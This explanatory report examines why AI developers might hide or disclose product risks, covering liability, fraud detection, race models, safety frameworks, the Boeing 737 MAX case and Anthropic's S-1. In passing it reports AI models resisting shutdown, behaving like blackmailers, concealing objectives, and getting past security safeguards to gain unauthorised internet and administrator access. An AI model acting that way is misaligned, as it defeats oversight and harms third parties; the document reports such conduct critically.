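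The problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose a company with $200m in assets has a 50% chance of causing $400m of harm, and a $50m precaution would cut the chance to 30%. The precaution is worth buying, because it prevents $80m of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company can lose no more than its $200m, so cutting the risk by 20 percentage points saves it only $40m, and it doesn't buy the precaution. Under negligence, the precaution frees it from liability altogether, which saves it $100m, so it pays the $50m.

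A company with few assets also has little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victim. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, considers requiring companies to hold enough assets or insurance before they do something risky. Either requirement can improve their decisions, but it may also shut out small firms whose work is worth having. Compulsory insurance helps most when the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it cannot, the company may become less careful because the insurer will pay for the harm.

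An insurer would find it much harder to check whether a developer's staff took a worrying test result seriously than whether a building has sprinklers.

The largest AI developers could pay a $400m judgment, so for ordinary claims, inability to pay is mostly a problem among the start-ups that build products on their models. These start-ups often sell to the people most at risk, and many have little to lose except their investors' money. Even the largest developer might be unable to pay damages for a catastrophe that killed thousands of people.

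### How often the truth comes out

It is hard to estimate q because nobody can count the risks that companies successfully hide. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) addressed this problem for financial misconduct by studying the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which followed the scandal that broke at its client Enron in late 2001. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen and had to find new auditors, while journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) looked for similar scandals. Misconduct that had begun before the collapse suddenly became much more likely to come out.

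The method compares Andersen's former clients with the clients of other auditors. Suppose misconduct came to light at 6% of the former Andersen clients and at 2% of the other companies. If both groups misbehaved equally often, and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every case, then normal scrutiny exposes one case in three. Dyck and colleagues checked the first assumption against eight measures of misconduct from before Andersen's collapse and found no sign that its clients were worse. The second assumption is surely too generous, and if the extra scrutiny missed some cases, the true detection rate is lower than the estimate.

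Their best estimate is that 33% of corporate fraud comes to light, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Depending on how fraud is defined, the estimate ranges from 29% for fraud detected by auditors to 52% for cases in which the US securities regulator took enforcement action. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), put the figure at one quarter. "Fraud" here mostly means alleged fraud, because the companies settled before any court decided whether they had intended to deceive.

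For the student chatbot, with $400m at stake, silence costs less than disclosure if the chance of exposure is below about 39%, which is within the confidence interval of these estimates. The cost of silence also depends on the delay. The table shows this cost in millions of dollars, with the same liability and discount rate.

| Years until the company pays | 1 in 4 chance of exposure | 1 in 3 chance | 1 in 2 chance |
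|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83 | 110 | 165 |
| 5 | 62 | 83 | 124 |
| 10 | 39 | 51 | 77 |
| 20 | 15 | 20 | 30 |

Disclosure costs $60m. At all these odds, it is cheaper than staying silent if the company would have to pay within five years, but more expensive if it would not have to pay for twenty years.

Securities fraud is an imperfect guide to dangerous products. It harms investors, who watch the share price and have lawyers ready to sue. A person injured by a product may also look for the cause, and a chatbot conversation leaves a written record that a relative can find, so q could be higher and T shorter for a single dramatic failure. For a slow harm such as dependence, the victims may never suspect the product, and q could be well below a third.

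### Choosing not to know

A company that never tests for a risk has nothing to disclose, which makes strategic ignorance attractive. A law that forces companies to publish their test results can make it more attractive.

Suppose one of the six chatbot companies hasn't tested its product and is deciding whether to do so, and each of the three results is equally likely. If disclosure is voluntary, it can charge $90 after a good result or $60 after a middling one, and after a poor result it can keep quiet and charge $52.50. That averages $67.50, or $15 more than it gets without testing. If the law makes it publish every result, it can charge an average of $60 after testing. But it can also charge $60 without testing, because buyers no longer suspect silent companies of hiding anything, so testing no longer raises the price it can expect.

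In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, companies still gain from testing under compulsory disclosure, because a company that knows its risk can set a better price. But the gain is always smaller than under voluntary disclosure, so companies test less. Society may end up better or worse off. Buyers see all the bad results that companies find, but companies find fewer results, good or bad, and some good products never get the evidence that would have persuaded people to buy them.

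*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) had reached a firmer conclusion with a different model, in which voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on gathering information and it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. So economic theory doesn't settle whether a disclosure law would do more good than harm. But it shows that such a law can reduce testing, so any assessment should count the tests companies stop running as well as the results they publish.

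Both the model and the chatbot example leave out the possibility that a company uses a test to fix its product. Fixing the product is often the best reason to test, and it applies whatever the disclosure rules are. This motive is strongest for faults that drive customers away, such as errors in code, and weaker for product behavior that keeps them coming back.

A regulator could avoid the problem by ordering companies to test as well as to publish, but it would need to know which tests to order. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. AI developers know far more than regulators about where their models might fail, so required tests are likely to miss more risks in AI than in bicycles.

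Liability rules also affect whether a company wants to know about a risk. Shavell (1992) studied this effect in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, he found that strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information, while the effect of negligence depends on the details of the rule. Under strict liability, a company must pay for any harm, so it gains nothing from ignorance, and knowing the risk helps it decide how much to spend on safety. Under negligence, ignorance is a defence if the court asks only whether the company dealt properly with the dangers it knew about, but not if the court also asks whether it should have looked for others.

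Strict liability has another advantage in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Buyers who know they will receive full compensation do not need to worry about the risk, so compulsory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The company adds its expected payments to its price, so a more dangerous product costs more. But this works only if the company can pay. A start-up selling a chatbot might not be able to, so its buyers would still have reason to worry.

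Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that insurance can make ignorance attractive even under strict liability, and even when the information is free. A company that doesn't know whether its product is dangerous can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it finds out, it may have to pay the higher price charged for dangerous products. A cautious company may prefer the certain premium to that gamble, although knowing would have helped it choose the right precautions.

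### Reputation and conscience

Companies have reasons to be honest that do not depend on courts. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, discuss how reputations and brand names can keep sellers to their promises when no third party enforces them. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, explains that sellers in their model keep quality high because they expect future prices to exceed their costs and want to go on earning those profits.

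Damage to its reputation can reverse the result for the student chatbot. Silence was cheaper when the company had only $200m to lose in court, but disclosure becomes cheaper again if exposure would also cost the company more than about $111m in future profits. A large company could plausibly lose that much. Dyck and colleagues, using earlier research, put the average loss from a detected fraud at 25% of the value of a company's shares. They put the loss from an undetected fraud at 11%, because covering up is expensive. Some of the fall after detection may correct a price that the fraud had inflated, so these figures probably overstate what a company would lose by hiding a product risk.

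An AI company that sells monthly subscriptions has a lot of future profit to protect, and its customers can leave quickly. They are most likely to leave over harms that they notice and mind. Concern for reputation does less to protect people who aren't customers, and it does little to restrain a start-up that expects to run out of money within months. That start-up probably also has few assets for a court to reach, so reputation and legal liability tend to be weak restraints on the same companies.

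Employees can expose a risk that customers would never have discovered. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied all the reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detection, which did not depend on the obvious monitors, such as investors, auditors and the securities regulator.

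Even if each employee is unlikely to expose a risk, the chance that someone will grows with the number who know about it. If ten people know, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. That is just enough to make disclosure cheaper than silence for the student chatbot company when the full $400m is at stake. With thirty people, the chance is 79%. Real employees influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a company that wants to keep a risk secret has a reason to tell as few of them as possible.

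Conscience is probably only part of why people speak out. Dyck and colleagues found that access to information and financial rewards both significantly affected who became a whistleblower. They found that concern for reputation generally seemed a weak motive, except among journalists covering large cases. An AI developer's staff have plenty of access to information, but those who own shares may lose money if they expose the company.

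## How competition affects testing and release

The last section's calculations assumed that each company decides alone. But a rival may launch first while a developer spends two more months on tests. That risk could lead the developer to cut the tests short, which leaves less evidence for anyone to disclose, or to release a product despite what the tests found.

### A race in which safety costs speed

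*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ. It then chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a team with capability 1.1 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.7.

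The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. In this example the winner's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best, given what the others pick. The result depends on what the teams know about one another. Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2.

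If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.99 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point, an expected gain of 0.005. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The two cancel out, so the team gains nothing by reducing safety.

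If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A strong team can be careful and still compete, while a weak one takes more risk because it would otherwise probably lose. The chance of disaster in this case is one in three.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A team with capability 1.4 facing one with 1.1 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because at any higher level the rival could overtake it by dropping all precautions. That race has a 70% chance of disaster. The average across all possible races is about 42%.

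Adding teams makes matters worse in this example. The table applies the paper's formulas with the same values of e and μ.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows its own | If everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team in a field of five expects to win only one race in five, so it seldom bears the consequences of its own corner-cutting. It still gains as much from cutting corners as it would against a single rival. Extra teams can reduce the danger in one situation, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. The best of five teams is then unlikely to be weak enough to gamble. Lower enmity between teams (e) always reduces the danger. With two teams,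 halving e cuts the 33% risk to 19% and the 42% risk to 23%.

The finding about information applies only to information about how strong the teams are. The model does not cover publishing a product's faults. The finding is a reason to be careful about publishing benchmark scores, which show rivals how close the race is, but it does not justify hiding a bad safety result.

Several of the model's assumptions may fail for AI companies. Its race has a single finishing line, whereas developers release new AI systems every few months and can win back customers they have lost. It also assumes that all safety slows a team down, but customers will pay for some kinds of safety, such as a coding agent that doesn't delete their files. The model has no courts, regulators or customers to punish a careless team. It assumes each team knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, but real developers often don't,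 and an overconfident one might take more risk than the model predicts. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, and the model is more useful for showing which changes would make a race more or less dangerous.

### When companies can afford to be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat careful development as a problem of cooperation. They name five conditions that make it easier:

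- high trust: each company expects the others to be careful;
- shared upside: all of them gain if all are careful;
- shared downside: all of them lose heavily if none is;
- low exposure: a company loses little by being careful alone;
- low advantage: a company gains little by being careless alone.

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to spend another month on tests. Each earns $30m if both test and $10m if neither does. If only one tests, it earns nothing and its rival earns $40m. Skipping the tests earns a developer $10m more whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn $10m each instead of $30m. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will test still earns more by skipping.

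Now suppose some hospitals refuse to buy from a developer that skipped the tests, so being the only one to skip them brings in just $20m. Each developer then earns more on average by testing if it thinks the chance that the other will test is above one in two. If we also assume that the only developer to test earns $5m instead of nothing, that threshold falls to one in three. But both will still skip the tests if each is convinced that the other will skip them.

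Beliefs matter a good deal once the incentives are roughly right. Askell and colleagues want people to correct the mistaken belief that developers' interests conflict more than they do. They also criticise an unwarranted focus on who is ahead, because a company preoccupied with its rank may reject an arrangement that would leave everyone better off.

### Boeing and the A320neo

The best-documented case of rivalry affecting what a company disclosed comes from aviation. In 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded the next year with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft first flown in the 1960s. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, certified the MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

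The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. One selling point was that existing 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1m per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

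The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Drawing attention to it might have led the FAA to require more training, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. According to the committee, Boeing also withheld the results of a simulator test in which one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing's pilot described the situation as "catastrophic". On both fatal flights, MCAS activated repeatedly because of a faulty sensor reading.

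Boeing knew about this risk from the simulator result, and played it down by withholding the result from the people who decided how to train pilots. The Southwest contract helps explain why, because Boeing would have lost $1m on every aircraft it sold to that airline if a frank description of MCAS had led the FAA to require simulator training.

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republican members called it "partisan". But in January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

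Rivalry with Airbus explains only part of what went wrong with Boeing's 737 MAX. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists faulty assumptions about design and performance among the report's five main factors, along with production pressures and a "culture of concealment." Silence also hurt Boeing financially. In *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, Levin (2020) puts the company's losses in the billions of dollars.

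### Less time for testing

No comparable investigation exists for AI, and much of the evidence about hurried testing comes from anonymous insiders. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for earlier ones. These people blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead. One person who had tested the earlier model GPT-4 said that some dangerous abilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

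Both accounts could be true. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which came out a few days later, distinguishes quick automated tests from "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. Every model the framework covers gets the automated tests. If the scores stay below set levels, OpenAI's internal safety group may recommend no further action, so the deep dives may never happen. The framework says that automated tests suit a company that can "develop and deploy better models more often than ever".

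Automated tests may work well for dangers that somebody has already thought of, but they are less likely to reveal unexpected ones. The abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 may have been unexpected.

Fast releases can also make slow tests much less useful. Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it revised its safety policy. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about whether its models could help people make biological weapons, but more powerful models become available before such studies finish. A company in this position might lack good evidence about the model it is selling even if it conceals nothing.

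Less frequent testing is not always a sign of haste. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lengthened the maximum interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six in 2024. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under OpenAI's framework, if the company can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI must first judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards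 "at a level more protective than the other AI developer".

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, which is narrower than it first appears. OpenAI can lower its safeguards only partway toward a careless rival's, so the clause could not start a race to the bottom by itself. Its weakness is the test of overall risk. Once a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, a second model that does the same may seem to add little danger, so the condition becomes easier to meet as rivals' models become more dangerous.

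A less conspicuous passage in OpenAI's framework may matter more often because it applies to any release. When the company's safety group decides whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", meaning dangerous models that other companies have already released. The framework does not require a separate announcement when this affects the decision.

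Some changes to the framework have no obvious connection with rivals. In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category. It said this was because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would handle persuasion through other policies.

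By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin also put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of its computing power, which is a large share to give up while competing with other companies. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI publicised this finding even though it made the product look more dangerous.

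In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic made a stricter promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

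Anthropic's new policy describes "a collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic loosened its promise because it fears this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen". It now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

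Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. This is close to the race model with public capabilities, where a team is careful only if it has a comfortable lead. Anthropic makes no firm promise about a close race against a careless rival, where a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage. It says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the two promises do not cover.

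Anthropic also gave reasons for the change other than competition. It wrote that its tests could not show whether the biological risk was low or high, and that American politics had turned against regulation. It also wrote that some of the stricter safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Even a company without competitors might have had to revise a promise of such protection.

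In the same revision, Anthropic weakened its promise to stop but committed to regular public risk reports, with outside review in certain circumstances. Competition can make a company less willing to delay a product without making it more secretive.

### The delays of autumn 2026

Nine months later, Anthropic did postpone the first stage of training for its next model, from November to January. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay would give the company time to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining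 to January*.

OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Their delays are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, which holds that competition prevents any company from stopping.

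But the delay may have done little to hold back dangerous capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone these capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

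Anthropic also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland's group expects that if Anthropic kept doing this as AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

These estimates measure the delay's benefit to everyone else but not its cost to Anthropic. A six-week delay could lose the company important customers even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days.

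Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the delay was real. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished the first stage of training other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a fake pause. A third said OpenAI had already slowed down by about the same amount. If so, the pause put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone would have.

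### How competition can reward safety

Amodei agrees that commercial competition can drive standards down, but argues that it can also raise them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. This fits his argument, although governments were also asking for such policies at the time.

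Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect on recruiting but worries that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. His larger objection is that Anthropic's attempt to lead the field also encourages other companies to go faster. Amodei admits this drawback but thinks the company's record justifies the strategy.

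Buyers can also make safety profitable. A bank that could be sued over a chatbot's mistakes has good reason to prefer a properly tested one. In the example of the two developers, a few hospitals with the same preference were enough to make testing worthwhile, provided each developer trusted the other to test.

A scandal at one company can also help its competitors. In 2019, the year regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX, Airbus delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing. A developer that expects to lose customers to rivals after a scandal has a reason to find its own faults before they hurt anyone, and its rivals have a reason to publicise any that it misses. These incentives are weaker if the public blames the whole industry. Parents who read about one harmful chatbot may stop trusting all of them, which would hurt every developer and give rivals less reason to expose the problem.

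Recruits and customers can read a developer's published policy, but they rarely know how long it tested a product. A developer that shortens its tests may therefore lose no customers until something goes wrong.

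## Investors, stock listings and public warnings of danger

Investors have more reason than customers to find out about a product's dangers, because a scandal could wipe out much of their investment. But existing shareholders lose money as soon as bad news comes out, so they may prefer that it come out after they have sold. Prospective buyers want to know before they pay, and the law on selling shares mostly protects them.

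### How investors influence what a company says

Frontier developers need enormous amounts of money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to pay roughly $800 billion for computing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut their use fairly quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. If its costs stayed the same, losing a ninth of its sales would eliminate that profit. A company in this position has a strong reason not to frighten its customers.

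Bad news can also cut a company's value long before it cuts profits. A textbook formula puts the value of a company at P / (r − g), where P is next year's profit, r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the yearly growth rate of profits. With a profit of $10 billion, r at 10% and g at 8%, the company is worth $500 billion. If investors come to expect growth of 7% instead, it is worth $333 billion, a third less, although it has not yet lost any customers. The formula exaggerates the effect because no company grows at one rate for ever, but shares in fast-growing companies are still very sensitive to changes in investors' expectations.

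In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its chatbot Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had presented its own chatbot the day before. They might react differently to news that a product is dangerous because it is so capable, and may even see a model that is alarmingly good at breaking into computers as a better investment.

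Employees often own shares too. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 on paper if a disclosure lowers the price by 5%, and so has a reason to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably. But insider trading law bars employees from selling while they know something important that the public does not, so those who want to sell have a reason to want the risk disclosed, or else judged unimportant. There is little evidence on how much either incentive affects what AI researchers report.

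Investors usually influence a company by electing its board, but OpenAI's investors once got their way without any votes. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Investors pressed for his return, Microsoft offered jobs to employees who left, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Staff had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many were also loyal to Altman, so money does not fully explain their threat to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The board had complete legal control but still lost because the people it depended on could leave.

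### What the law makes a company tell investors

American law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts, but does not require them to disclose everything they know. A fact is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court set this test in 1976 in a case about shareholder votes, *TSC Industries v. Northway*, and applied it to share trading in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). An omitted fact is material if disclosing it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. For events that may never happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be.

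The maker of the student chatbot described earlier expects claims of $200 million. If the company is worth $1 billion, that is a fifth of its value and plainly material. If it is worth $1 trillion, the claims are 0.02% of its value, and its lawyers might well advise that investors don't need to know, even though the students are hurt just as badly. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, warn companies against relying on percentages alone, since a small sum can matter for other reasons, but materiality still depends on what a fact means to shareholders.

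Before a company first sells shares to the public in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a registration statement with the SEC, usually on Form S-1. The statement includes *risk factors*, which warn investors about what could go wrong. If it contains a material falsehood, or leaves out a material fact that the rules required or that investors needed to avoid being misled, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly, but the company cannot. Once the shares are trading, investors who sue over later statements generally have to prove intent or recklessness. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission supports such a claim under the main antifraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

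In 2021 an appeals court reasoned that a company can mislead investors by warning that something *could* happen when it already has. The case concerned Google's social network, Google+. In 2018 Google's staff discovered that a fault in the network had left users' private data exposed. Shareholders later alleged that an internal memo had warned that regulators would take an interest if the news came out, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. The court let the main part of their suit proceed. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024, so no court decided whether it had deceived anyone.

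### Ninety-four pages of risk factors

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Its risk factors section is about 69,800 words long, the longest among the technology companies Mills compares. The next longest, from the quantum computing company Quantinuum, has 50,400 words, and Meta's had 15,600. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300 pages.

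Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. It warns that misaligned systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also says AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and tried to resist shutdown. A catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, which would leave victims to claim against Anthropic's own assets.

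Other warnings describe things that have already happened. Anthropic reported that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. In this report, Anthropic avoided the mistake that Google's shareholders complained of, which was to present past events as possibilities.

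Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best models, but concedes that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company may become less able to measure how well aligned they are as they improve. The models also write much of Anthropic's code and do a growing share of its safety research, so misaligned behaviour in that work could affect future models.

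A long list of warnings is only weak evidence of candour. Investors can sue a company for leaving out a danger, but they can rarely show that they lost money because it warned them too much, and a specific warning helps the company in court if the danger occurs. Lawyers therefore tend to add risk factors and seldom remove them. The SEC does not vouch for the filings, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

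### Who controls Anthropic

People who buy shares in the offering will have almost no say in how Anthropic is run. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the five classes of stock in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | Most matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
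| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | The same matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election of a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

If most of the co-founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes, which gives outside investors more influence. The founders lose these votes once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

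This structure protects the founders from being outvoted, but they still have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, or around 1.4% of the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might be worth more than $1 trillion when it listed. At $1 trillion, a 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $1.4 billion on paper. Because they have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, they would personally lose about $280 million of that. The other $1.1 billion or so would come out of their donations, which they may also care about.

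Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, those of people materially affected by its conduct, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This mostly allows directors to put safety ahead of profit rather than requiring them to. If they delay a profitable model to make it safer, a shareholder will find it hard to argue that they should have put profit first. But they have much the same legal protection if they release the model, provided they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public harmed by the model cannot. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million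 worth, whichever is less.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more direct power. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial stake. The trustees elect and remove most of the directors, so they could replace a board that insisted on releasing a dangerous model, and the new directors could dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees have no vote on other shareholder matters, and they cannot act on test results they haven't been shown. The four current trustees are a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

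Others can also override the trustees. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent, and called this "a kind of failsafe". Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's but pointed to investors' power to terminate the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as now allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. The trust could therefore stop a release that outside shareholders wanted, but it would probably fail, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, if founders and staff united against it.

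### What critics say is missing

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing presents every harm as a risk to Anthropic. It even lists the company's public statements about risk, because they "may be used against us in litigation". The filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability in people who leave their work to a machine. Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" on the risks to everyone else. It would explain, for instance, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

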